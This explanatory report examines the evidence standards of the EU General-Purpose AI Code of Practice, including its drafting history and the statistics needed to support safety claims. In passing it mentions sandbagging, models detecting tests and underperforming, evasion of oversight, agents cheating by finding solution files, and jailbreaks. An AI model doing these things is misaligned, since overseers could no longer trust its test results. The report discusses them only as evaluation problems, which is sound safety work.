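# Scientific rigour in AI safety codes of practice: what counts as adequate evidence for a safety claim

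## What are AI safety codes of practice, and what is a safety claim?

An AI safety code of practice is a set of written commitments about how the developer of a powerful AI model will look for dangers in the model, reduce them and report on this work. Developers sign such a code voluntarily, though a law may back it. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which accompanies the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Code covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their own products, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Before releasing the most capable models, developers must show that the risks are acceptable.

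A safety claim is a statement that a model, its safeguards or its remaining risk meet some standard of safety. A developer makes one when it tells a regulator that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon. Most of the difficulty is in showing that such a claim is true. The AI Act specifies very little about how good the evidence must be, and the Code exists largely to fill that gap.

### From the AI Act to the Code

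Article 55(1) of the Act sets out the legal duty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that keeps an online edition of the Act, gives the full text in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The duty applies only to providers (companies that put a model on the market) whose models carry systemic risk, which means large-scale risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, with a significant impact on the EU market and the potential to spread widely. These providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including tests in which someone deliberately attacks the model. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

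Article 55(1) does not specify what the standardised protocols are. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code of practice drawn up under Article 56 to demonstrate compliance until a European harmonised standard is published. A company that follows a harmonised standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator starts from the assumption that it has met its duties. A code gives less assurance. The Code's objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could therefore carry out every measure and still be asked whether its evaluations were good enough for Article 55.

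Drafting of the Code began in July 2024. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the work. More than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states took part in three rounds of consultation and sent more than 1,600 written submissions. The Commission announced the final text on 10 July 2025 in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). On 1 August it published an opinion that the Code meets the requirements of the Act, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reported. The duties began to apply the next day. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, started a year later, on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent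 its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

The Code has three chapters. The Transparency chapter provides a form for documenting models, and the Copyright chapter sets out a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Both apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The Safety and Security chapter, which is the one relevant to safety claims, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the English text. A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will judge risk. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, analyses them (partly by testing the model) and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. It must complete this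 cycle at least once before release, and it sends the AI Office a Model Report with its evidence and its reasons for going ahead.

The number of companies covered depends on where the Act sets its threshold. It presumes that a model has the relevant abilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). In a statement published alongside the Safety and Security chapter, the experts who chaired its drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. They warned that, on some estimates, hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and they asked the Commission to adjust the threshold or find other ways to keep the focus on the frontier. So the drafters had a handful of leading developers in mind when they decided how much evidence to ask for. If the threshold stays where it is, the same requirements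 will also apply to companies quite unlike those developers.

### Who has signed, and what signing brings

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported in August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission listed 28 by April 2026. In September 2026 its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Eight companies had left the list since April and one had joined, but none of the eight was a well-known developer of frontier models, so the fall matters less than it looks. Elon Musk's company xAI is separate from the 21 because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and it has to prove by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta, which said in 2025 that it would not sign, is not on the list, and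 neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The figure of 21 is a poor guide to how many companies have put their safety evidence under the Code. The Commission does not list signatories by chapter, and a company that neither has nor plans a systemic-risk model can choose whether to sign the safety chapter. The chairs' statement gives a better idea of the core group, since its examples of covered models were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from signatories.

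Signatories mostly get an easier relationship with the regulator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that enforcement for them will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. The AI Office also promised to treat signatories that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith. The Commission's questions and answers tied this leniency to the first year. A company that doesn't sign must report the measures it has taken and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

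The Code is voluntary and formally creates no new obligations, but the gap analysis makes it less optional in practice. A company that refuses to sign may well end up explaining, measure by measure, how its own practice compares with the Code. Signing is a loose commitment, since signatories can withdraw at any time and the AI Office will invite them to sign the new version when the text changes. The office is to review the Code at least every two years.

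### Four risks and the main kinds of test

A signatory must assess four risks for each model that the Safety and Security chapter covers, regardless of what other risks it finds. The first is that the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier for unskilled people to obtain. The second is loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people with important decisions to make.

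Signatories must also search for further systemic risks, and the chapter suggests places to look, from major accidents to public mental health and the concentration of power. For these other risks, a signatory may set its own test of acceptability if levels of ability are a poor fit. For the four named risks, it must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of ability or risk, fixed in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. Tiers suit cyber offence fairly well, because a model either breaks into a test system or fails to. It is harder to see which measurable abilities should define the tiers for manipulation, where much of the harm depends on how millions of people respond.

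To find out where a model stands, developers run model evaluations, tests of what a model can do, tends to do or brings about. Four kinds come up constantly:

- A question set puts fixed questions to the model, say on how to rescue a failed laboratory procedure, and scores the answers.
- A task-based test gives the model a job and the tools to do it, such as getting into a practice network, and checks whether it succeeds.
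- In red-teaming, testers play the adversary and try to make the model or its safeguards misbehave.
- An uplift study compares what people achieve with the model's help and without it.

The chapter's own list is longer and includes simulations, "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault in order to study it) and proxy tests that stand in for classified material. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing, in case the model has abilities or tendencies that nobody thought to test for.

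These methods differ in how closely they measure the harm itself. A high score on a question set shows that the model has knowledge, but whether that knowledge would help an attacker has to be argued separately. An uplift study measures the help directly, but on volunteers, under laboratory conditions, and usually with a safe substitute for the real thing. The appropriate method depends on what the developer wants to claim.

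### Four kinds of safety claim

Suppose a company wants to release a model that writes and runs software, and the risk being assessed is cyber offence. The company could defend the release with any of four claims, and excellent evidence for one may provide almost no support for another.

**The model lacks a dangerous ability.** A company might claim that its model cannot find and exploit an unknown flaw in well-defended software without an expert's help. Its evidence will be that the model failed at such tasks in testing, which only counts if the testers made a serious effort to get it to succeed, known as elicitation. Under Appendix 3 of the Safety and Security chapter, signatories must match the elicitation skill of the attackers in their own risk scenarios by adjusting the prompts, tools and computing power, and by training the model further. They must also minimise the chance that the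 model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it.

**The safeguards hold.** Even if the model is good at finding flaws, the company can claim that its refusal training and filters will stop malicious users from getting a working attack, including when they try a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the safeguards. Scores from the unprotected model cannot support this claim. Testers need to switch the protections on and have a determined opponent try to get past them. The chapter asks signatories to consider whether safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has got past them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A jailbreak that someone discovers a month after release can invalidate a test result that was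 accurate at the time. The form of release matters too, because a filter on the company's servers does not affect copies of the model that people download and run themselves.

**The model has no dangerous tendency.** Unlike the earlier claims, which concern danger from users, this one is about what the model does when nobody has asked for harm. For example, a company might claim that its model, when given access to a customer's network to fix a fault, will not enter systems outside the job or switch off the monitoring. The model may be able to do both, so a test of ability would not show whether it will. The company needs a record of the model's conduct across many varied situations that resemble real work, including some chosen because they might provoke bad conduct. It also needs some reason to think that any good conduct was not merely a result of the model recognising a test. The glossary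 covers this possibility by defining "deception" to include cases in which a model detects an evaluation and underperforms.

**The remaining risk is acceptable.** Release depends on this claim, and no single test can measure it. The company might claim that, with its safeguards in place, the model adds so little to the chance of a major attack on a hospital network that it can be released. To support this, the company needs a scenario for how the harm would happen and estimates of its probability and severity. It bases those estimates on evidence about the model's abilities, tendencies and safeguards, and on outside information such as records of past incidents. The chapter accepts estimates in words, such as "moderate", as well as numbers. The company then compares the result with a criterion of acceptability, leaving a safety margin for error and change. Signatories write and justify that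 criterion themselves. Part of the claim is therefore a judgement about how much risk it is acceptable to impose on other people, which more testing will not settle.

One claim can substitute for another. If the model cannot produce a dangerous attack, flaws in the filter hardly matter. If it can, the case for release depends mostly on the filter, so Appendix 3.3 ties the depth of safeguard testing to how much the decision depends on those safeguards. A developer whose models keep improving will therefore eventually have to give up the claim about ability and defend the others, for which it may have much less evidence.

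### Claim, evidence and argument

It is easy to run a claim together with its evidence. "The model solved none of our 40 hacking tasks" is evidence. "The model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack" is a claim. To get from the sentence about 40 tasks to the sentence about cyberattacks, the company has to add an argument, which in this case would need at least the following premises:

1. The tasks were no harder than what a real attacker would want done.
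2. The testers worked at least as skilfully as that attacker would, with tools as good.
3. The model was trying.
4. Nobody will make it much more capable after release by connecting it to better software.

Any of these could be false even if the count of 40 failures is accurate. A critic may therefore accept the test and still doubt the claim, and running the same 40 tasks again would not persuade them.

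Signatories must give the AI Office both the argument and the evidence for a safety claim. Measure 7.2 of the Safety and Security chapter requires their Model Report to include a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. One thorough way to present this justification is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The chapter's requirements are much more exacting for the evidence than for the argument. Evaluations must meet a standard of "high scientific and technical rigour", which the glossary breaks down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The justification must be "detailed", but the glossary has no entry for what makes a justification sound.

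## What does the EU Code mean by "high scientific and technical rigour"?

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out the requirement of rigour in one sentence, in Appendix 3.1 of its Safety and Security chapter. That sentence names the three parts of rigour, and the glossary at the back of the chapter defines them. A recital gives each term its glossary meaning throughout the chapter, so the definitions are as much a part of the commitment as the appendix.

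### Three requirements

In the earlier example, a company's model solved none of 40 hacking tasks. The evaluation has internal validity if 40 failures is the correct result for the test as the company ran it. The glossary requires results that are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free of methodological flaws that could undermine them. If the practice network had crashed during six of the attempts, those six failures would not be evidence about the model, and the evaluation would not meet this requirement.

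The glossary lists eleven ways of showing internal validity. Several are standard in any experimental science: a large enough sample, measures of statistical significance and power (power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size), control of other factors that might explain the result, and disclosure of the test settings.

Other items address problems specific to AI. Developers can keep test questions out of the training data, because a model that has already seen the answers may score well without having the ability being tested. One way to do this is to include a canary string, a unique run of characters, in the test files so that developers can find those files and filter them out before training. Developers can also re-run an evaluation under different conditions, such as stronger prompts or weaker safeguards, and closely review what the model did at each step.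 When people label the outputs, developers can hide information that might bias the labellers, or report how often the labellers agree. The remaining items cover whether evaluators can follow the model's reasoning, whether the model can evade oversight, and how the developer creates and manages new tests.

External validity requires results to be "suitably calibrated" to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the evaluation environment. The glossary has only three suggestions for this: document the test environment, document how it differs from real conditions, and show how diverse it is. For example, if a test stops the model after an hour but a real attack could run for weeks, the company would have to record that difference. A test documented in perfect detail would still fail the definition if its results predicted nothing about the model's behaviour in real conditions. The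 suggestions give the company and the AI Office very little help in deciding how closely a test must match those conditions.

An evaluation is reproducible if others can get consistent results from the same input data, computational techniques, code and test conditions. Developers may show this through peer review or reproduction by independent third parties, by securely giving the AI Office enough data, code and documentation, or by using publicly available interfaces, tools and technical standards. The glossary joins these options with "and/or", so a developer could argue that its test is reproducible because it used public tools, even if nobody has repeated it. A result can also be reproducible but wrong. If the practice network crashes for the second team as well, both teams will count the same six failures.

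The three requirements do not include construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A company could run a flawless, repeatable test that measures the wrong skill. The AI Office would then have to object under external validity, because the score is a poor proxy for anything an attacker would do.

### What the wording leaves open

All these ways of showing rigour are examples. Each list begins with "may be shown by, e.g." rather than "including", which the same glossary defines as introducing a required minimum. A signatory can therefore skip half the items and still argue that its results are valid. That argument may be correct, since blinding the graders, for example, is unnecessary when a computer checks whether the model got into the network.

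None of the lists contains a number. Samples must be "large enough" and re-runs should happen "multiple times", so the quality of the evidence is left to judgement. The chapter does give figures for time and paperwork. It treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and it requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation in the Model Report.

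Some tests are exempt from the requirement. Under Measure 1.2, signatories must keep checking a model with "lighter-touch" evaluations, which "need not adhere to Appendix 3", at trigger points that they choose and justify, such as a certain amount of training or a new group of users. The exemption seems sensible, since no company could run a full uplift study every few weeks while it trains a model. But the results of these quick tests help determine whether the signatory goes on to a deeper assessment. A full assessment is compulsory before release, whatever these tests show. During development and after release, a careless quick test could give a false all-clear, and there might be no rigorous test afterwards to correct it.

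Measure 3.2 separately requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". A company that only follows best practice therefore falls short, although in many industries it would have a good defence. A recital relaxes the requirement somewhat by letting signatories use a less advanced method where that method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code does not say who decides where the forefront lies. The requirement is also in tension with reproducibility, since the newest method is usually the one that the fewest people have repeated.

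The glossary entry for rigour refers readers to Appendix 3.2, which is about elicitation, rather than Appendix 3.1. This may be a numbering error. If the reference is intentional, it implies that a test isn't rigorous when it makes only a weak attempt to bring out the model's abilities, even if its statistics are sound.

### From an open question to the final text

The drafters knew the term was vague. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024), which the working group chairs released in November 2024, called for high scientific rigour in Sub-Measure 10.3 and put an open question to participants: "How should high scientific rigor be operationalised?" Operationalising a term means turning it into something people can check. The chairs had two aims that are in tension here. They wanted measures specific enough for developers to know clearly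 how to satisfy them, and they wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which was open for comment until 15 January 2025, gave a fairly concrete answer. Its definitions of validity and reproducibility are close to the final ones. It had a further criterion, portability, which means that other researchers can easily set up and run the evaluation themselves. It also proposed four numerical indicators for the evaluations that a developer uses as evidence in its Model Report:

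- 75% show high internal and external validity.
- 50% of those for the highest risk tier have a successful reproduction behind them.
- 25% are fully portable (0% for small and medium-sized firms).
- 100% report their uncertainty.

By July 2025, after one more draft, all four indicators had gone. The rest of the rigour requirement had changed too.

| | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | High internal and external validity; "appropriate levels" of reproducibility and portability | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |
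| Departures from the standard | Permitted where appropriate, with an explanation in the Model Report | No general permission, but lighter-touch evaluations fall outside Appendix 3 |
| Uncertainty | A commitment to report it, along with the limits of the methods | Significance and power among the examples; no separate commitment in Appendix 3 |
| Peer review | The quality standard to aim for, above all on the most severe risks | One optional way to show reproducibility |
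| State of the art | Methods that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best | The forefront of the field, beyond best practice |
| Methods that fall short | Saturated benchmarks, and any method on an AI Office list | No list in Appendix 3 |

Some of these changes made the text stricter. Developers had needed "appropriate levels" of reproducibility, which is now required without that qualifier. The list for internal validity gained items on biased labelling, reading the model's reasoning and evasion of oversight. The second draft counted skilled elicitation and the involvement of domain experts as signs of external validity, and both now have their own requirements elsewhere in Appendix 3.

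The final text drops the second draft's duty to document departures, which is probably the most important loss for enforcement. A developer must still describe how it ran and scored its evaluations, but it can present them all as compliant and leave the AI Office to find any weaknesses. The proposed AI Office list of inadequate methods would also have been useful. The regulator could have decided once, for all developers, that a test was no longer adequate, instead of arguing the point over each Model Report.

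Dropping the numerical indicators was a smaller loss than it looks, and the 75% target deserved to go. It assumed that someone had already decided which evaluations were valid, which is the hard part. It would also have been easy to game. Suppose a developer has 20 evaluations and 12 of them are valid, a share of 60%. If it leaves four of the weak ones out of the report, the share rises to 12 in 16, or 75%. The developer has met the target without improving any test, and the AI Office has less information, because a weak exploratory test can still turn up something alarming. The chairs had warned in the second draft that the indicators were preliminary.

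By contrast, anyone could check the 100% target for reporting uncertainty by reading the report, and a developer could meet it only by doing what the drafters wanted. Dropping it saved developers very little work.

### Who has tried to fill the gap

Researchers proposed answers before the Code was final. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a paper from the same month as the first draft, observed that no standards yet existed to promote the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose models. It called for evaluations to have the four qualities that later appeared in the second draft, and for a dedicated EU taskforce to develop standards and keep them current.

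RAND, an American policy research institute, published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) two months before the final text. It compiles practices that may promote the three qualities that ended up in Appendix 3.1. RAND drew them from fields with longer experience of dealing with bad experiments, including statistics, psychology, economics and biology, and arranged them by the four stages of an evaluation: design, implementation, execution and documentation. Some apply to benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), some to uplift studies, and some to every kind of test. The arrangement by stage is useful because a developer who chose too small a sample at the design stage can't fix it at the documentation stage. RAND's intended audience includes developers covered by the AI Act, but its suggestions, which it calls a "preliminary compilation", are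 not binding.

Since then, advice has grown quickly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reports a systematic review that extracted 730 recommendations from 52 studies of how to evaluate AI and preserved the disagreements between the studies. This variety is a problem for a regulator, because a developer can find a respectable source for most of what it wants to do.

Governments have begun to narrow the choice. The EU belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members also include the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. In July 2026 the network, which used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, published *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers. *Best Practice* cites the three requirements of Appendix 3 in a footnote and treats construct validity as a separate step, in which evaluators should define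 exactly what they want to measure and then explain why the chosen tasks measure it.

Much of the guide is specific enough to check. When evaluators adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, they should use different test items from those that produce the final score. The Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Evaluators should run several trials on each item and report standard errors or confidence intervals. If an AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades. Full logs should record the model version, the provider and the exact version of the test code. Evaluators should also read transcripts for signs of cheating, such as looking up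 answers online or finding a solution file in the test environment.

The Network offers less advice on external validity. It recommends reporting any sign in a model's output that the model has recognised a test, but warns that the absence of such signs does not prove the model was unaware, and that measuring unspoken awareness is still an open research problem.

The guide covers only automated evaluations, in which software or another model grades the answers. It excludes red-teaming, uplift studies, tests of a model's tendencies and the interpretation of results, and it leaves most of the special problems of agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) to other documents. Automated evaluations are also the example that Measure 1.2 of the Code gives of lighter-touch tests, which need not meet Appendix 3. The advice is still relevant to full assessments, because developers use automated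 tests in those too. But the guide's title describes it as best practice, and the Code requires more than best practice, so a signatory that followed all the advice could not be sure that it had done enough.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for measurement and technical standards, has worked on the same problem, and the Network based its guide partly on a NIST draft about automated benchmarks. NIST wrote in its call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for validity and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge". Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and the Network was still citing the initial public draft in July. In another publication, which sets out statistical models for benchmark results, NIST warns that common ways of analysing such results can rest on unstated assumptions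 or misjudge uncertainty, to the point where the figures are no use for making decisions.

PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reported that NIST has also started a voluntary testing programme that uses blind data, or test material that developers haven't seen. This addresses the problem of models that have trained on the answers. NIST cautioned against reading too much into early results from a small number of datasets and tasks.

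*AI benchmarking nine challenges and way forward* (2025), from the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, calls for tests that are harder to game and protocols that keep results up to date as models improve. It concludes that helping to assess which benchmarks can be trusted will be an important task for policymakers. This conclusion, published two months after the Code, describes much the same task as the list that the drafters had taken out.

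Uplift studies need a different kind of guidance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, does not cover all the details that matter for these studies and refers evaluators to other disciplines. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that randomly assign who gets the model's help.

### A general standard or fixed minimums?

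The best argument for keeping the requirement general is that nobody knows what next year's tests will need. For example, the second draft's list for internal validity included nothing on reading a model's reasoning or on evasion of oversight, and the drafters had added both by the following July. If the earlier list had been fixed and exhaustive, it would have been out of date before the Code took effect.

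Fixed numbers also don't suit every evaluation method. If the AI Office turned the Network's suggested split into a rule, a developer with thousands of multiple-choice questions could comply easily. But a developer with 40 hacking tasks, each of which took an expert weeks to build, would have to tune on about 30 of them and report its result on only 8 to 12. A model's failure at 8 tasks is much weaker evidence than its failure at 40, so the rule would weaken the safety claim. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb for this kind of reason. NIST's draft framework of August 2026 similarly helps organisations build their own evaluations "rather than relying on one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

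But a standard that nobody can clearly fail is hard to enforce. Suppose the company runs each of its 40 tasks once and reports "0 of 40" with no statement of uncertainty. An official at the AI Office thinks one run is too few, because models often give different answers to the same prompt. The company replies that it read every transcript, that the glossary mentions re-runs only as an example, and that more runs would have been very expensive. The official then has to show that using a single run is a shortcoming that "could undermine the results", and may need an expert to do so. If the Code required five runs per task, the official could settle the dispute quickly by pointing out that the company did only one.

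The company can also invoke the EU law principle of proportionality, which obliges the regulator to match its actions to their purpose. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* describes the resulting task as getting meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. A recital of the Code repeats the principle for the depth of assessment. With a vague standard, the company and the regulator would have to work out what is proportionate case by case, and the company will nearly always know more about its own tests than the regulator does.

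Vagueness can also help the regulator, because a compulsory list covers only the faults its drafters thought of. For example, a developer could run 500 tasks ten times each and report careful confidence intervals, but use questions the model had seen in training. That test would satisfy a rule about sample size and repetition, but it would still breach the general duty of internal validity. The Code also requires its measures to be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. That makes it harder for a developer to defend a useless test on a technicality.

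The two approaches are easier to combine than the dispute suggests, because the objections to fixed minimums apply mostly to thresholds for quality, such as a sample size or a percentage of valid tests, which work badly when methods differ. Rules about handling and disclosure depend much less on the method. Almost any evaluation can come with a statement of its uncertainty, a complete log and an account of which data the developer used for tuning. An official can check each of these without knowing more about the model than the developer does. The second draft already covered the rare case where a rule makes no sense, by allowing the developer to depart from it and explain why in the Model Report.

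The AI Office may not need a new Code to set a short list of minimums. Under the Code, readers must interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance the office issues on the AI Act, and signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the same ground. Either guidance or standards could set the minimums and be updated as often as the methods change. The list would settle the argument about the missing statement of uncertainty in the company's "0 of 40". Someone with the relevant expertise would still have to apply the general standard to judge whether the 40 tasks resemble anything a real attacker would attempt.

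## How many tests does a safety claim need?

The company in the earlier example could answer one of the AI Office's objections itself by calculating how much its "0 of 40" result rules out. Under the Code, a sample need only be "large enough", and how large that is depends on the claim. Forty tasks are enough to support a weak claim but not a strong one.

### How precise is a score?

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. If the testers drew those questions at random from a much larger pool, another sample of 100 would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how far a sample's score typically is from the model's score on the whole pool. For questions marked either right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here that is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

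A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from about 40% to 60%. If the testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true score. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended that developers print the standard error and the number of questions next to every score. But the standard error formula needs a large sample, and it breaks down when a score is close to zero. For the company's 0 of 40, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model can never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the mathematical result that justifies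 the formula for large samples. Exact methods and Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior assumptions, were much more reliable. The choice of method matters a lot for tests of dangerous abilities because they are often small.

### What a clean record shows

An unsafe outcome is any result that would count against the claim, such as a successful break-in. If unsafe outcomes occur at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)^n. When none have occurred, the exact 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n.

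Medicine has used this "rule of three" for decades. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing evidence on side effects, recommends it because observing zero events does not show that a treatment is harmless. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and notes that drug regulators rely on it.

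| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Rate below 10% | 29 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Rate below 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | About 30,000 |

The first three figures appear in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, and the last follows from the same formula. All four figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use.

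The bound for the company's 40 clean tasks lets it claim that the model would succeed at fewer than about 7% of similar tasks, provided the tasks work properly. That isn't very reassuring, since a criminal group could use the model against hundreds of targets and be content with a few successes.

Each unsafe outcome increases the number of trials needed to support a safety claim. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with software that learns to control machines by trial and error, gives the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, 105 if there are two and 132 if there are three.

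Moving from one of those numbers to the next after a failure raises the chance of wrongly passing a model. If a company plans 45 trials, sees one failure, then runs 32 more without another and declares success at 77, it has given the model two chances to pass. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would pass about 14.5% of the time under this procedure, instead of the 10% that the stated confidence allows. Continuing to 105 and 132 trials would increase the error further.

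Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, calculate an upper bound on the chance that the next session produces a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, much as an ecologist might estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as it drops below a threshold set beforehand. On records of real coding agents, the method gave tighter bounds than a simple correction for repeated checks. The bound doesn't account for how bad a failure is, so a catastrophic kind could still be among those not yet seen.

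This arithmetic is impossible if a developer reports only a percentage. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that "0%" does not establish that there were no unsafe outcomes unless the developer also gives the number of trials and its rounding rule. For example, four unsafe outcomes in 1,000 trials round to 0% to the nearest whole percent.

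Even a very long clean record may be poor evidence about rare harms. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used public set. If the model gives no harmful answers, the result bounds the rate of harmful answers at 0.57%, which is useful if the worry is a rate of 1%. But the same result does little to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from a rate of 1 in 2,000. It multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 43%.

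Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, recommends better attacks over longer lists of prompts. If a red team could get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign by that team would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. These percentages are invented for illustration. A company using this argument would have to measure its own team's success rates, for instance on model organisms with a known fault. That would be difficult, but probably easier than running 30,000 independent trials of a task that takes hours.

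### When 400 results are not 400 trials

Test questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading test for language models, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several questions wrong together. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when allowing for the groups. About 1,000 independent questions would have given the same precision. The company's hacking tasks would have the same problem if half of them depended on the same trick.

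Repeated runs cause a similar confusion. If the company runs each of its 40 tasks ten times without a success, it has 400 results, and the upper bound on the model's success rate appears to be 3/400, or less than 1%. That bound applies to the model's average performance on those 40 tasks. For a claim about hacking tasks in general, the company still has a sample of only 40 tasks, and in the worst case the bound is about 7%.

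Some repetition is still useful. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. In Miller's example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. No number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. After the first few runs, the company would therefore usually learn more from new tasks.

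A developer comparing a new model with an older one should give both the same questions and analyse the difference in their results question by question. This removes much of the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others. In another of Miller's examples, it reduces the variance by a third without any extra testing.

### Why a small study finds nothing

An uplift study has to detect a difference between two groups of people, which usually takes more participants than one would expect. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a laboratory procedure with the internet alone, and a developer wants to know whether its model raises this to 10%. A standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

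n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to the usual 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The formula gives 432 people, and a slightly more exact version gives about 435. The whole study would need some 870 participants. To detect a rise from 5% to 7.5%, it would need about 1,470 in each group.

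With 50 people in each group, the study would detect the doubling roughly 15% of the time. The rest of the time, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference". *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a handbook for engineers and computer scientists, explains that a non-significant result is consistent both with no difference and with a study too small to find one. This gives developers a bad incentive, because the cheapest way to get a reassuring result is to recruit fewer people.

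### Making the developer prove that the difference is small

An equivalence test removes that incentive. The researchers choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. They claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin in both directions. A non-inferiority test checks only one direction. It suits an uplift study, where the concern is that a model might make novices better at producing viruses. In both tests, researchers assume the difference is too large unless the data show otherwise, so a small study fails because its confidence interval is too wide.

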